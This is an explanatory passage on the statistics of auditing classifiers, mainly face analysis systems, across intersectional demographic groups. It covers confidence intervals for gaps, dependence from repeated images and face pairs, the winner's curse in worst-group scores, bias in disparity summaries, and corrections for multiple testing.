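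Readers often compare two groups by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. If they don't, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in error rates, but the gap may be larger than chance would explain even if they do.

Suppose a system gets ten people wrong in one group of 100 and 22 in another. The Wilson intervals are 5.5% to 17.4% and 15.0% to 31.1%, so they overlap. However, a 95% interval for the gap itself runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two margins of error together, as if the first group's rate were far too low and the second group's far too high in the same sample. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. For independent groups, the variances add instead, so the standard error of the gap is

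√( SE₁² + SE₂² ),

which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. If both standard errors are equal, two Wald intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92 of them, while the interval for the gap excludes zero from 2.77.

The evaluator should therefore calculate an interval for the gap. The simplest method is to extend 1.96 of these combined standard errors on either side of it, but this has the same problem with zero errors as the Wald interval. Newcombe's method, a standard alternative, builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. If group 1 has the observed rate *p̂*₁ and Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and group 2 has *p̂*₂, *l*₂ and *u*₂, the limits for the gap are

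lower: (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) − √( (*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)² )

upper: (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) + √( (*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)² + (*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)² ).

For the South African portraits, this gives a gap between darker and lighter women of 10 to 31 points, which rules out a small gap even with only 27 lighter women. The observed gap between lighter women and lighter men is zero, but the interval runs from about minus 6 to plus 12 points, so the classifier could still be somewhat better or considerably worse for lighter women.

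### Several images of the same person

All of these formulas assume independent observations. Gender Shades used one portrait per person, but many test sets have several portraits of each person. A classifier that misclassifies someone in one photograph will often misclassify them in the next, so the second photograph adds less information than a photograph of someone new.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of observations. For independent observations, the variance of an error rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving this for *n* and using the actual variance, including the effect of dependence, gives

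*n*_eff = *p*(1 − *p*) / Var(*p̂*).

If each person contributes *m* images and the errors on two images of the same person have correlation ρ, then *N* images have an effective size of *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For example, a group of 50 people with 12 images each has 600 images. If the errors are uncorrelated, the effective size is 600. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 92, and with a correlation of 1 it is 50, because each person's images are then either all right or all wrong.

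The evaluator can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula or estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing one, with replacement, recalculates the error rate for each, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It has to draw people, each with all their images, because drawing single images would treat images of the same person as independent.

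*Faces or Models?* (2026), a study of age gaps in the recognition of facial expressions, uses this approach on a dataset with 12 photographs of each person. It also shows that reusing people can mislead in less obvious ways. Some of its analyses repeated an experiment over 20 random splits of the same people, about 57 of whom appeared repeatedly. In a simulation with no true effect, a test that treated the splits as independent found a false effect in 25% of datasets. A test based on each person's average result found one in 3%, below the 5% that such tests allow.

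*meval*, a software toolbox from Sutariya and Petersen (2025), calculates Wilson intervals for the accuracy and sensitivity of medical imaging models in combined groups of patients. In their test on chest X-rays, they kept one image per patient. Their skin lesion data can include several lesions from one patient, so the Wilson intervals there may be too narrow.

### Pairs of faces

The problem is harder in face recognition because each observation compares two images, and the same person appears in many comparisons. With 50 people and five images each, there are 500 comparisons between images of the same person, which are used to calculate the false non-match rate, and 30,625 between images of different people, which are used to calculate the false match rate. Each person appears in 1,225 of the different-person comparisons, so one person who looks like many others can raise the false match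 rate noticeably.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked out how much this matters. Let *G* be the number of people, with the same number of images each. Let *V* be the variance of the false match rate for one pair of people, and *C* the covariance between the rates for two pairs that share a person, which measures how strongly the two rates rise and fall together. The variance of the overall false match rate is

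2*V* / (*G*(*G* − 1)) + 4(*G* − 2)*C* / (*G*(*G* − 1)).

The first term is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of people, because the number of pairs grows roughly with that square. The second is inversely proportional to the number of people, so it shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates unless *C* is zero. An interval that treats all comparisons as independent leaves out the second term, which matters more as people are added.

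The researchers then compared six ways of calculating 95% intervals on simulated data with 50 people and five images each. They generated artificial versions of the numerical descriptions that face recognition systems extract from images, and set the matching threshold to produce a known error rate. They repeated this up to 1,000 times and counted how often each method's interval contained that rate.

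| Method | How it handles reused people | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | treats all comparisons as independent | too narrow at higher rates | too narrow at higher rates |
| Subsets bootstrap | draws people and keeps each one's comparisons with everyone | too narrow at all rates | fails when errors are rare |
| Two-level bootstrap | does the same, then also resamples the comparisons | too narrow at all rates | fails when errors are rare |
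| Vertex bootstrap | draws people and keeps only comparisons among them | good at 1%, too wide at 0.1% | fails when errors are rare |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | gives each person a random weight of 0 or 2 | good at 1%, too wide at 0.1% | fails when errors are rare |
| Adjusted Wilson | uses the effective sample size | close to 95% | close to 95% |

The subsets bootstrap fails on false matches because it resamples only one side of each comparison. When it draws a person, it keeps that person's comparisons with everyone in the original data, including people it did not draw. According to the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues, it captures only about a quarter of the variance in large samples. Its intervals are then about half as wide as they should be, which would reduce coverage from 95% to about 67%.

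All four bootstraps have trouble with very rare errors, for the same reason as the Wald interval. At a false non-match rate of 0.1%, the 500 comparisons contain half an error on average. If the original sample has no errors, neither does any sample drawn from it, and the interval collapses to zero.

The wrong method can also show a gap where none exists. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two algorithms with the same underlying false match rate of 10%. In their example, the naive Wilson, subsets and two-level intervals all made one algorithm look worse than the other.

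They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval because it is the only method that handles both rare errors and people who appear in more than one pair. It replaces *n* in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, estimated from the data. Since that estimate fails when there are no errors, they set a minimum effective sample size. For false non-matches, the minimum is the number of people. For false matches, it is half that number, which is the most pairs that can be formed without using anyone twice. They consider the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps good alternatives when error rates are large relative to the sample, and advise strongly against the other three methods.

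The researchers also tested the methods on real photographs, drawing groups of 50 people from MORPH, the collection of mugshots. At a false non-match rate of 1%, however, every method had too little coverage, including the adjusted Wilson interval. One possible reason is that different people's photographs are not fully independent either, for example if the police took them on the same day with the same camera and lighting. The "true" rates in this test were also estimates. The adjusted interval is the best of the six, but its coverage is not guaranteed.

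The MORPH data also show that more photographs per person can partly make up for having fewer people. At a false non-match rate of 1%, about 820 people with five images each give the same precision as 400 people with ten or 300 with 15. Going from five images to ten roughly halves the number of people needed and barely changes the total number of photographs. A further increase to 15 reduces the number of people by only another quarter and requires 500 more photographs.

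### What newer work has added

Some newer tools still count every comparison. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, examined 62 datasets of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data and found that many reported error rates could be far from the true ones. To estimate how many comparisons are needed to measure an error rate to within 10% of its value, they divide 370 by the rate, so a false match rate of 0.1% would require 370,000 comparisons. This rule treats comparisons as independent, so Fallahi and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as a lower bound.

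That bound can be much too low. With five images each, 173 people are enough to produce 370,000 comparisons between different people, but they form only 14,878 distinct pairs. If each pair counts once, the expected number of false matches is about 15, and the uncertainty is around 50% of the error rate instead of 10%.

Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, used images of products, birds, cars and other objects to test the assumption that pairs are independent. An upper limit for the false match rate based on this assumption should have held in 95% of random draws of the data, but in the worst case it failed in 55% of them. The assumption also makes the standard error too small, and Khazem's formula shows that this underestimate grows with the size of the test. With one image per identity, a false match rate of 1%, and rates for individual identities whose standard deviation equals their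 average, the standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4 for 50 identities and 4.6 for 1,000.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured the effective sample size of IJB-C, a widely used face recognition benchmark. Its official test has 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but only 3,531 people. They resampled the people 1,000 times and found that the comparisons were equivalent to about 1.2 million independent ones at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 2.7 million at one in a million. Dependence between comparisons matters less when false matches are rarer, as Fogliato and colleagues had predicted.

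These effective sizes are roughly a thousand times the minimum that Fogliato and colleagues use for false matches, so the adjusted Wilson interval is probably far too wide when a test finds no false matches. With 50 people, the minimum effective size is 25, which gives an upper limit of 13%. Treating all 30,625 comparisons as independent gives a limit of 0.013%, which is far too low. Counting each of the 1,225 distinct pairs of people once gives 0.3%. In IJB-C, the effective size was between a fifth and a half of the number of distinct pairs, so 0.3% is probably somewhat too low, but much closer than 13% or 0.013%.

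The number of people also limits which error rates a test can measure. A common rule of thumb requires at least ten expected false matches. Dai and colleagues calculate that measuring a false match rate of one in 10,000, the setting researchers most often use to report IJB-C results, requires at least 448 people even if every pair of people is independent. Measuring that rate within an intersectional group would require at least 448 people from that group, and most of the combined groups in FHIBE, the Sony benchmark, are far smaller.

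## Why does the worst group look worse than it is?

A confidence interval for one group assumes that the evaluator chose the group before seeing its result. Intersectional evaluations often highlight the group with the lowest score, which can only be identified after the results are in. That score may be low because the system works less well for the group, because the sample happened to include more people than usual on whom the system fails, or both. Picking the lowest score favors groups with unlucky samples. A new sample is not expected to repeat that bad luck, so the group's score tends to rise when the evaluator tests the system on new people from the same group.

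Researchers who run experiments call this effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies trials of competing product versions, defines it as the difference between the winning version's measured result and its true average. The winner usually does less well after the trial. For the same reason, the group that scores worst in an evaluation usually does better when tested again.

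### Twelve equal groups

Suppose a face classifier has a true accuracy of 90% for each of 12 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. The standard error of each group's score is 4.2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 12 scores will be 82.7% and the highest 96.2%, a gap of about 14 points due only to chance. In about a quarter of such evaluations, at least one group will score 80% or less. If the evaluator then tests the lowest group on 50 new people, its expected score is 90%, a rise of more than seven points with no change to the classifier.

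The expected gap between the best and worst groups is roughly the standard error times a multiplier that grows with the number of groups. The multiplier is 1.13 for two groups, 3.26 for 12 and 5.02 for 100. With 50 people in each group, the gap is about 5 points for two groups, 14 for 12 and 21 for 100. In practice it grows faster, because adding attributes divides the same people into smaller groups. With 600 people in total, the average gap is about 2 points between two groups of 300, and about 22 points between the best and worst of 24 groups of 25.

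The same thing happens in image classification. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark whose groups combine an image's class and visual style, gives a statistical argument that the expected accuracy of the worst group falls as the number of groups grows, especially when the groups are small. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) examines classifiers that give a set of possible labels for each image, which should include the right one at least 90% of the time in every group. In the worst group, the sets included it only 85.6% to 88.4% of the time on average. Part of this shortfall arises because the lowest of several noisy rates is biased downwards. In simulations, the worst of four groups fell short even when the method met the 90% target exactly.

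### One number for many groups

With dozens of groups, evaluators often condense the results into a disparity summary, such as the highest rate minus the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such summaries in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They found five in research papers and fairness software and added the variance. The last column of the table gives each summary's approximate average value in the example with 12 equal groups of 50.

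| Summary | Calculation | Value if all groups are equal | Average value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | highest rate minus lowest rate | 0 | 14 points |
| Max-min ratio | highest rate divided by lowest rate | 1 | 1.17 |
| Max absolute difference | largest distance of any group from the average rate | 0 | 8 points |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance of the groups from the average rate | 0 | 3 points |
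| Variance | sum of the squared distances, divided by the number of groups minus one | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Generalized entropy index (parameter 2) | average squared distance, divided by twice the square of the average rate | 0 | 0.001 |

Microsoft's open-source toolkit Fairlearn uses the first two, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the last. The condition that Kearns and colleagues set for every group is a version of the third, weighted by group size.

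All six summaries are biased upwards, meaning that on average they overstate the differences between groups. They ignore the direction of a difference, so chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out. For example, if two groups of 50 both have a true accuracy of 90%, the first group's score minus the second's is positive in some samples and negative in others, and averages zero. The size of the gap is never negative, and it averages about 5 points. Lum and colleagues proved that the mean absolute deviation and the max absolute difference are biased in this way. For the variance, they also calculated the exact size of the bias.

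Suppose there are *K* groups. Group *k* has a true rate μ*ₖ*, and the evaluator observes the rate *Yₖ* with standard error σ*ₖ*. Sampling error adds its own variance to the average square of a measurement, so *Yₖ*² is on average μ*ₖ*² + σ*ₖ*². The average of all *K* observed rates is less noisy, and its square exceeds the square of the true average by only (σ₁² + … + σ*ₖ*²)/*K*², where the sum runs over all the groups. Substituting both into the formula for the variance gives

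expected observed variance = true variance + average of the groups' sampling variances.

In the example, the true variance is 0 and every group has a sampling variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018, so the expected observed variance is also 0.0018. Its square root, 4.2 percentage points, is the standard error of a single group.

Lum and colleagues then tested all six summaries in simulations. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, spaced the true accuracies evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the bias grew with the number of groups. This can mislead an evaluator who compares attributes. If a system's accuracy varies equally by age and by language, but there are 15 age groups and 40 languages, the disparity by language will look larger. This pattern can change when group sizes are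 unequal, because a few tiny groups can add more noise than many medium-sized ones.

The formula for the variance also leads to a correction: estimating each group's sampling variance and subtracting the average of these estimates from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies still use it. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. In further simulations with 100 groups, the corrected estimates were centered on the true variance.

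### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

An evaluator would also want a confidence interval for the summary. The usual method is again the bootstrap, but it can fail completely for summaries of disparity across many small groups.

In one of the simulations by Lum and colleagues, all 100 groups had 50 people and a true accuracy of 80%. The sampling variance of each group is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the observed accuracies have a variance of about 0.0032 even though the true variance is zero. The bootstrap treats the observed accuracies as the true ones and adds a second round of sampling error, almost as large as the first. The variance in the bootstrap samples therefore averages about 0.0063, and subtracting the sampling variance once still leaves about 0.0032. With 100 groups, this figure changes little from one bootstrap sample to the next, so the interval never includes zero.

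The solution is to subtract both rounds of error. For a group of *n* people with a true rate μ, the variance of a bootstrapped rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/*n* − μ(1 − μ)/*n*².

The "double-corrected" estimator calculates this for each group in each bootstrap sample, using the bootstrapped rate in place of μ, and subtracts the average from that sample's variance. Lum and colleagues checked how often each type of 95% interval contained the true variance. Their groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the true accuracy was either 80% in every group or between 10% and 90%.

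| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups are truly equal, the ordinary interval indicates a disparity every time. In that case, the double-corrected interval has more than 95% coverage, partly because the estimate can't fall below the true disparity of zero, so the interval can miss zero on only one side.

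In 2022, Lum and colleagues noted that Fairlearn did not measure the uncertainty of its summaries. The toolkit now has a bootstrap option, described in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*. It uses the ordinary bootstrap, so users who apply it to a summary of many small groups should expect the same problem.

### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues also applied their method to Adult, a table of personal characteristics for 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Although Adult contains no images, the statistics are the same for any system that gets each person either right or wrong. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on the 30% of people set aside for testing. They measured how much its results varied across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. White people made up 86% of the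 test set, and people aged 86 to 95 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model identified. The uncorrected intervals for both race and age excluded zero, which would suggest a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may therefore have worked equally well for everyone, though the data don't show that it did.

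The correction is probably too small for the smallest groups. Like the Wald interval, it estimates the sampling variance from the observed rate, so the estimate is always zero for a group of one person, even though the true sampling variance is at its largest for a group that size. Many combinations of race and age in Adult have only one person, so even the double-corrected figure for combined groups may overstate the disparity. The method also applies only to the variance, which doesn't show which group fares badly.

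*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes another summary, based on the confidence interval for the gap between each group and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. Otherwise, it counts as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, so a gap of 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21 counts as 3 points. The summary is the average of these values over all groups. It is much less sensitive to noise than the other summaries, but a real failure in a small group can also count as zero.

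The same work shows that trying to remove gaps that may be due to chance can make a model's predictions worse. It used a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, divided into about 31 overlapping groups. An ordinary model had almost no statistically significant gaps in its true positive rate. When the researchers penalized every observed gap during training, the model's prediction loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, roughly what a model would get by giving every applicant a 50% chance. When they penalized only gaps larger than chance would explain, the loss stayed close to the ordinary model's.

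### A 26-point gap in face analysis

Some audits mainly aim to find the worst group. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) combined demographic attributes with visual conditions such as lighting, image quality and facial accessories. They trained two types of gender classifier on each of three face datasets, calculated accuracy for every combination, and ranked the combinations from worst to best. For two of the datasets, they estimated lighting from each image's brightness and quality from its sharpness, and divided both into low, medium and high.

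The largest gap was 26.43 points on UTKFace, where a ResNet-50 classifier was right on 92.34% of all images but only 65.91% of those in the worst group. The combination matters, because the lowest accuracy for any single visual condition was 86.59%, for brightly lit images. The largest gaps on the other two datasets were 21.61 points on FairFace and 8.17 on CelebA.

Aslam and colleagues left out groups below a minimum size "to avoid unstable estimates", but they don't report that minimum, the number of groups, the size of any group or any confidence intervals. The smallest group that could produce an accuracy of 65.91% has 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. Another of the study's worst-group scores, 74.19%, fits 23 correct out of 31. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but the worst groups may well have had only 30 to 50 images.

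If the worst UTKFace group had 44 images and a true accuracy equal to the overall 92.34%, the standard error of its measured accuracy would be 4.0 points. In an audit of 50 to 100 such groups, chance would produce a worst-group gap of about 10 to 12 points. The observed gap is more than twice that, too large for chance alone to explain. The probability of 15 or more errors in one such group is about one in two million, so even a search through 1,000 such groups would almost never find one with that many errors.

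The formula from Lum and colleagues also suggests that most of the variation between groups is real. The standard deviation of the group accuracies was 7.97 points, so their variance was about 64 squared points. Sampling error would account for about 16 of those in groups of 44 images, and for less in larger groups.

Luck probably still made the worst group look worse than it is. If luck accounts for the same share of the group's 26-point gap as it does of the variance, about a quarter, then about 7 points of the gap are luck. The share could be closer to half, because scores are noisier for a group whose true accuracy is around 75% than for one at 92%. On these rough assumptions, the group's accuracy on new images would be between 73% and 78%. That would still be a serious failure, but the gap would be 14 to 20 points instead of 26.

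The CelebA results are much weaker evidence. The ResNet-50 classifier was right on 98.94% of all images and 91.43% of those in the worst group. The size of that group is missing, and 91.43% could mean three errors among 35 images or six among 70. If 50 to 100 groups of 35 images all had the overall accuracy, the probability that at least one would have three or more errors is between 26% and 45%. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if the worst group had 70 images.

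Aslam and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with several methods intended to help weak groups and repeated the audit. On UTKFace, Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors, reduced ResNet-50's gap from 26.43 to 16.68 points. Almost 3 points of this reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy, from 92.34% to 89.41%. The worst group's accuracy rose from 65.91% to 72.73%, which would be three more correct images if it was the same group of 44. Aslam and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and another seed might also have changed the predictions for a few images. They conclude that no method was consistently best across datasets and classifiers, but noise of this size could also change the ranking of the methods.

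### Testing the worst group again

The most direct way to remove the effect of selection is to find the worst group on one set of data and measure it on another. The evaluator ranks the groups on one part of the test set, fixes the definition of the worst one, including the cut-offs for brightness and sharpness, and calculates its accuracy on images not used in the ranking. The luck that put the group at the bottom does not carry over to these images, so the search doesn't bias the new estimate, and an ordinary interval is valid again. Aslam and colleagues report no such check. Their second audit used the same group definitions but tested retrained classifiers, so it was not a check on the original estimates.

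Collecting new images would be better than splitting the existing test set, which would leave only about 22 of the group's 44 images in each part. If true accuracy is 75% for the group and accuracy is 92% for everyone else, measured on a large sample, about 50 new images, each of a different person, would be enough for an 80% chance of confirming the gap.

Evaluators who can't collect new data can still correct for selection statistically. Medical researchers face the same problem when they search a clinical trial for the patients who benefit most. In simulations in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), the true effect in the selected group was above the ordinary 95% lower limit in only 86.6% to 91.8% of cases. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes Guo and He's 2021 remedy for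 groups defined in advance. Their bootstrap first moves every group's estimate most of the way towards the highest one, so that the groups are nearly tied. It then picks the highest estimate in each bootstrap sample, which shows how much selection tends to inflate that estimate. The same approach should work for the lowest accuracy, but it requires the results for every group the evaluator searched, not just the worst.

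### Can the ranking of models change too?

Developers also use worst-group scores to choose between models. Suppose two classifiers both have a true accuracy of 90% for all 12 groups in the example. If each is tested on its own sample, their worst-group scores will differ by about 3 points on average, even though neither is more accurate. Testing both on the same people usually reduces the difference, because they tend to fail on some of the same images.

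Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared how accurately language models classified text from the worst group when given different written instructions. In a test on toxic comments, the best of 36 instructions improved this score by 1.9 points. On average, chance alone would have produced a best improvement of 2.7 points. Each group had the same number of examples, so unusually small groups were not the cause.

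The worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. In a test with six languages, one instruction raised accuracy for Amharic, which had started lowest, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend tracking the group that was worst at the start as well as the current worst.

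Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely one model is to be really better than another in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, again using tabular data. They compared models on accuracy and on the gap in true positive rates between two groups. They used the counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each group to simulate many plausible values for both measures, then counted how often one model had both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the other.

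On the Adult data, two models had the same measured accuracy of 80.5%, but one had a gap of 5 points and the other 14. The probability that the first model had both a smaller gap and higher accuracy was only 0.30, almost entirely because of uncertainty about accuracy. The probability that it had a smaller gap but lower accuracy was 0.69, so it was almost certainly fairer, with a total probability of 0.99.

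On the German loan data, the order did reverse. One model had higher accuracy (71% against 61%) and a smaller gap (11 points against 15), but the estimated probability that it was better on both measures was 0.144, compared with 0.322 for the other model. This is strange, because sampling error should make a lead less certain without favoring the model that is behind. Barrainkua and colleagues also found that results on this dataset changed considerably with how they split it for training and testing, which may partly explain the reversal. The case is better evidence that the comparison was unstable than that the second model was better.

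*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) mainly studies how uncertain a model is about each individual, though it is sometimes cited for such reversals. Its comparison of fairness methods on US income data shows how close a ranking can be. On equalized odds, a measure of differences in error rates between groups, the two best methods scored 0.080 and 0.092 (lower is better), each with a spread of 0.05, which is too close to say which method is fairer. On a measure of differences between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, the best method scored 0.029 and an ordinary model 0.18, each with a spread of 0.02, so that difference is far too large to be noise.

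## Which of many observed gaps can be called real?

Testing the worst group on new data shows whether that one group's gap is real. But an intersectional evaluation usually produces dozens of gaps, and its readers want to know which reflect real differences.

Suppose an evaluator compares each of 40 groups with a fixed reference, using a separate test at the 5% level for each, and the system works equally well for all of them. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator would find 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant gaps on average, even though none is real. This is the multiple-testing problem. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

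### Three corrections on one list

Some corrections for multiple testing limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of flagging at least one group that has no real gap. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false.

The table shows the results of applying three common corrections, each set to 5%, to invented p-values for eight groups. A gap can be called real only if its p-value is at or below the limit.

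| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Methods that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | all three |
| B | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| C | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| D | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| E | 0.040 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | none |
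| F | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | none |
| G | 0.450 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | none |
| H | 0.800 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | none |

Without a correction, the evaluator would flag groups A to E. The Bonferroni correction, which Xiang and colleagues used with FHIBE, divides 5% by the number of tests. With eight tests, each has a false alarm chance of 0.625%, so the family-wise chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%. Only group A's gap is significant at the 0.625% threshold.

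Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Once group A has passed, only seven groups are left that could produce a false alarm, so the limit can rise. Group B then also passes. Since Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a list of p-values.

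The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of flags that are false. The limit for the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values is *k* × 0.05/*m*. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Here the largest is group D's, so the method also flags group C, even though C's p-value is above its own limit. The reasoning is that if none of the eight groups had a real gap, a cut-off at D's limit of 0.025 would produce 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 false flags on average, which is 5% of the four flags the evaluator has.

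Controlling the family-wise error rate requires larger samples when there are many groups. For a single comparison, telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one with 80% power takes 430 people per group. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, it takes about 910. If each group still has only 430 people, the power of each corrected comparison falls to about 33%.

### An accusation or a search for faults

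An evaluator who publicly accuses a company of failing a particular group needs family-wise control, because a single false accusation harms the company and the evaluator's credibility. False discovery control is too weak because its 5% is an average over the whole list, and the flags near the cut-off are more doubtful than those at the top. It suits developers searching their own system for faults, who can check each flag before acting on it. A few false flags do them little harm, while a strict correction would leave real failures undiscovered. The two methods also work well in sequence. If the developers retest groups A to D on new people, Holm's method has to correct for only four tests.

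Statisticians disagree about how serious it is to flag a gap that isn't real. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider this less serious than wrongly certifying that a system treats a group well, so they use false discovery control for flags and family-wise control for certificates. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, point out that a false declaration of unfairness can have serious regulatory and organizational consequences. The right choice of error control depends on what happens after a gap is flagged.

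### Overlapping groups

Intersectional evaluations often test women, older women and older Black women in the same analysis. These groups share members, so an unlucky sample of older Black women affects all three results. This overlap doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them tend to occur together.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods limit the chance of any false alarm however much the groups overlap, but overlap makes them stricter than necessary. Ten tests on nearly the same people offer far fewer than ten separate chances of a false alarm, yet both methods correct for ten.

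The Benjamini–Hochberg method can exceed its limit on the expected share of false flags under some kinds of dependence between p-values. However, Cherian and Candès proved that in large samples it stays within the limit for any pattern of overlap between groups, provided that each person's result is either right or wrong and the reference rate is known in advance. Under these conditions, the p-values of overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together, a kind of dependence the method can handle. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work more widely. In their tests on US census data, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit, even when the reference had to be estimated.

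Overlap can still make a list of flags misleading. If the evaluator adds eight overlapping slices of group A to the table, all with tiny p-values, there are 16 tests and group E is 13th in order. Its limit rises from 0.031 to 0.041, so the method now flags group E, although nothing about that group has changed.

The number of flags also overstates the number of separate problems. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes an audit of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Two races, two sexes and three age bands form 12 separate cells, but the audit covered 35 overlapping groups, such as everyone of one race or everyone of one sex. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, it flagged 27 of the 35 on average. Those flags could all come from failures in a few of the 12 cells.

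### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A flag does not show how large a gap might be. Cherian and Candès therefore calculate a lower or upper limit for every group's gap, with a 95% chance that all the limits are correct at once. An evaluator can pick out the worst group and quote its limit without correcting further for the search.

The method uses a bootstrap. For each new sample, the evaluator calculates how far each group's gap exceeds its observed gap. These differences are larger for small groups, so the evaluator scales them by group size, then records only the largest. After several hundred repetitions, 95% of the recorded values lie below some number *t*. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower limit for a group is

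observed gap − *t* × *s* / √(group's share of the test set),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual results in the whole test set. A group with 4% of the people has twice the margin of a group with 16%. Because every new sample includes all the groups, overlapping groups rise and fall together as they would in a real sample. This makes the limits less strict than Bonferroni's.

The scaling becomes unstable for very small groups, so the formula changes below a minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their experiments. Halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide below that share, compared with 1.4 times above it. The limits for such small groups are correct but often too wide to be useful.

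The collection of groups can even be infinite, such as every possible age range. In a test set of 1,000 people, these ranges can pick out at most about 500,000 different sets of people. The proof requires this number to grow slowly enough as the test set grows, which it does for ranges and combinations of ranges, but not for the collection of every conceivable group.

In a demonstration with 4,000 artificial data points, Cherian and Candès tested a model that predicts a range of values meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 intervals of the input variable, which could stand for age ranges. They found with 95% confidence that the predicted range contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

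The 95% confidence level is guaranteed only for large samples. In simulations with limits set to 90%, all the limits held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 data points, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. An evaluator testing on a few hundred people should therefore treat the stated confidence as slightly too high.

Cherian and Candès also examined COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 defendants. They searched the combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, limiting false discoveries to 10%. Earlier work had found a higher rate for African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès found it mainly among younger African-American defendants, and they also flagged nearly every other group under 25. The method needs only a system's results and the group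 labels, so it would work the same way for a face classifier.

### A test that adapts to group size

All these corrections start from p-values or gaps for individual groups, which are unreliable when the groups are tiny. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one test for large groups and another for small ones. It mainly studies the gap in the rate of positive predictions between a group and everyone else, but the method also works for error rates.

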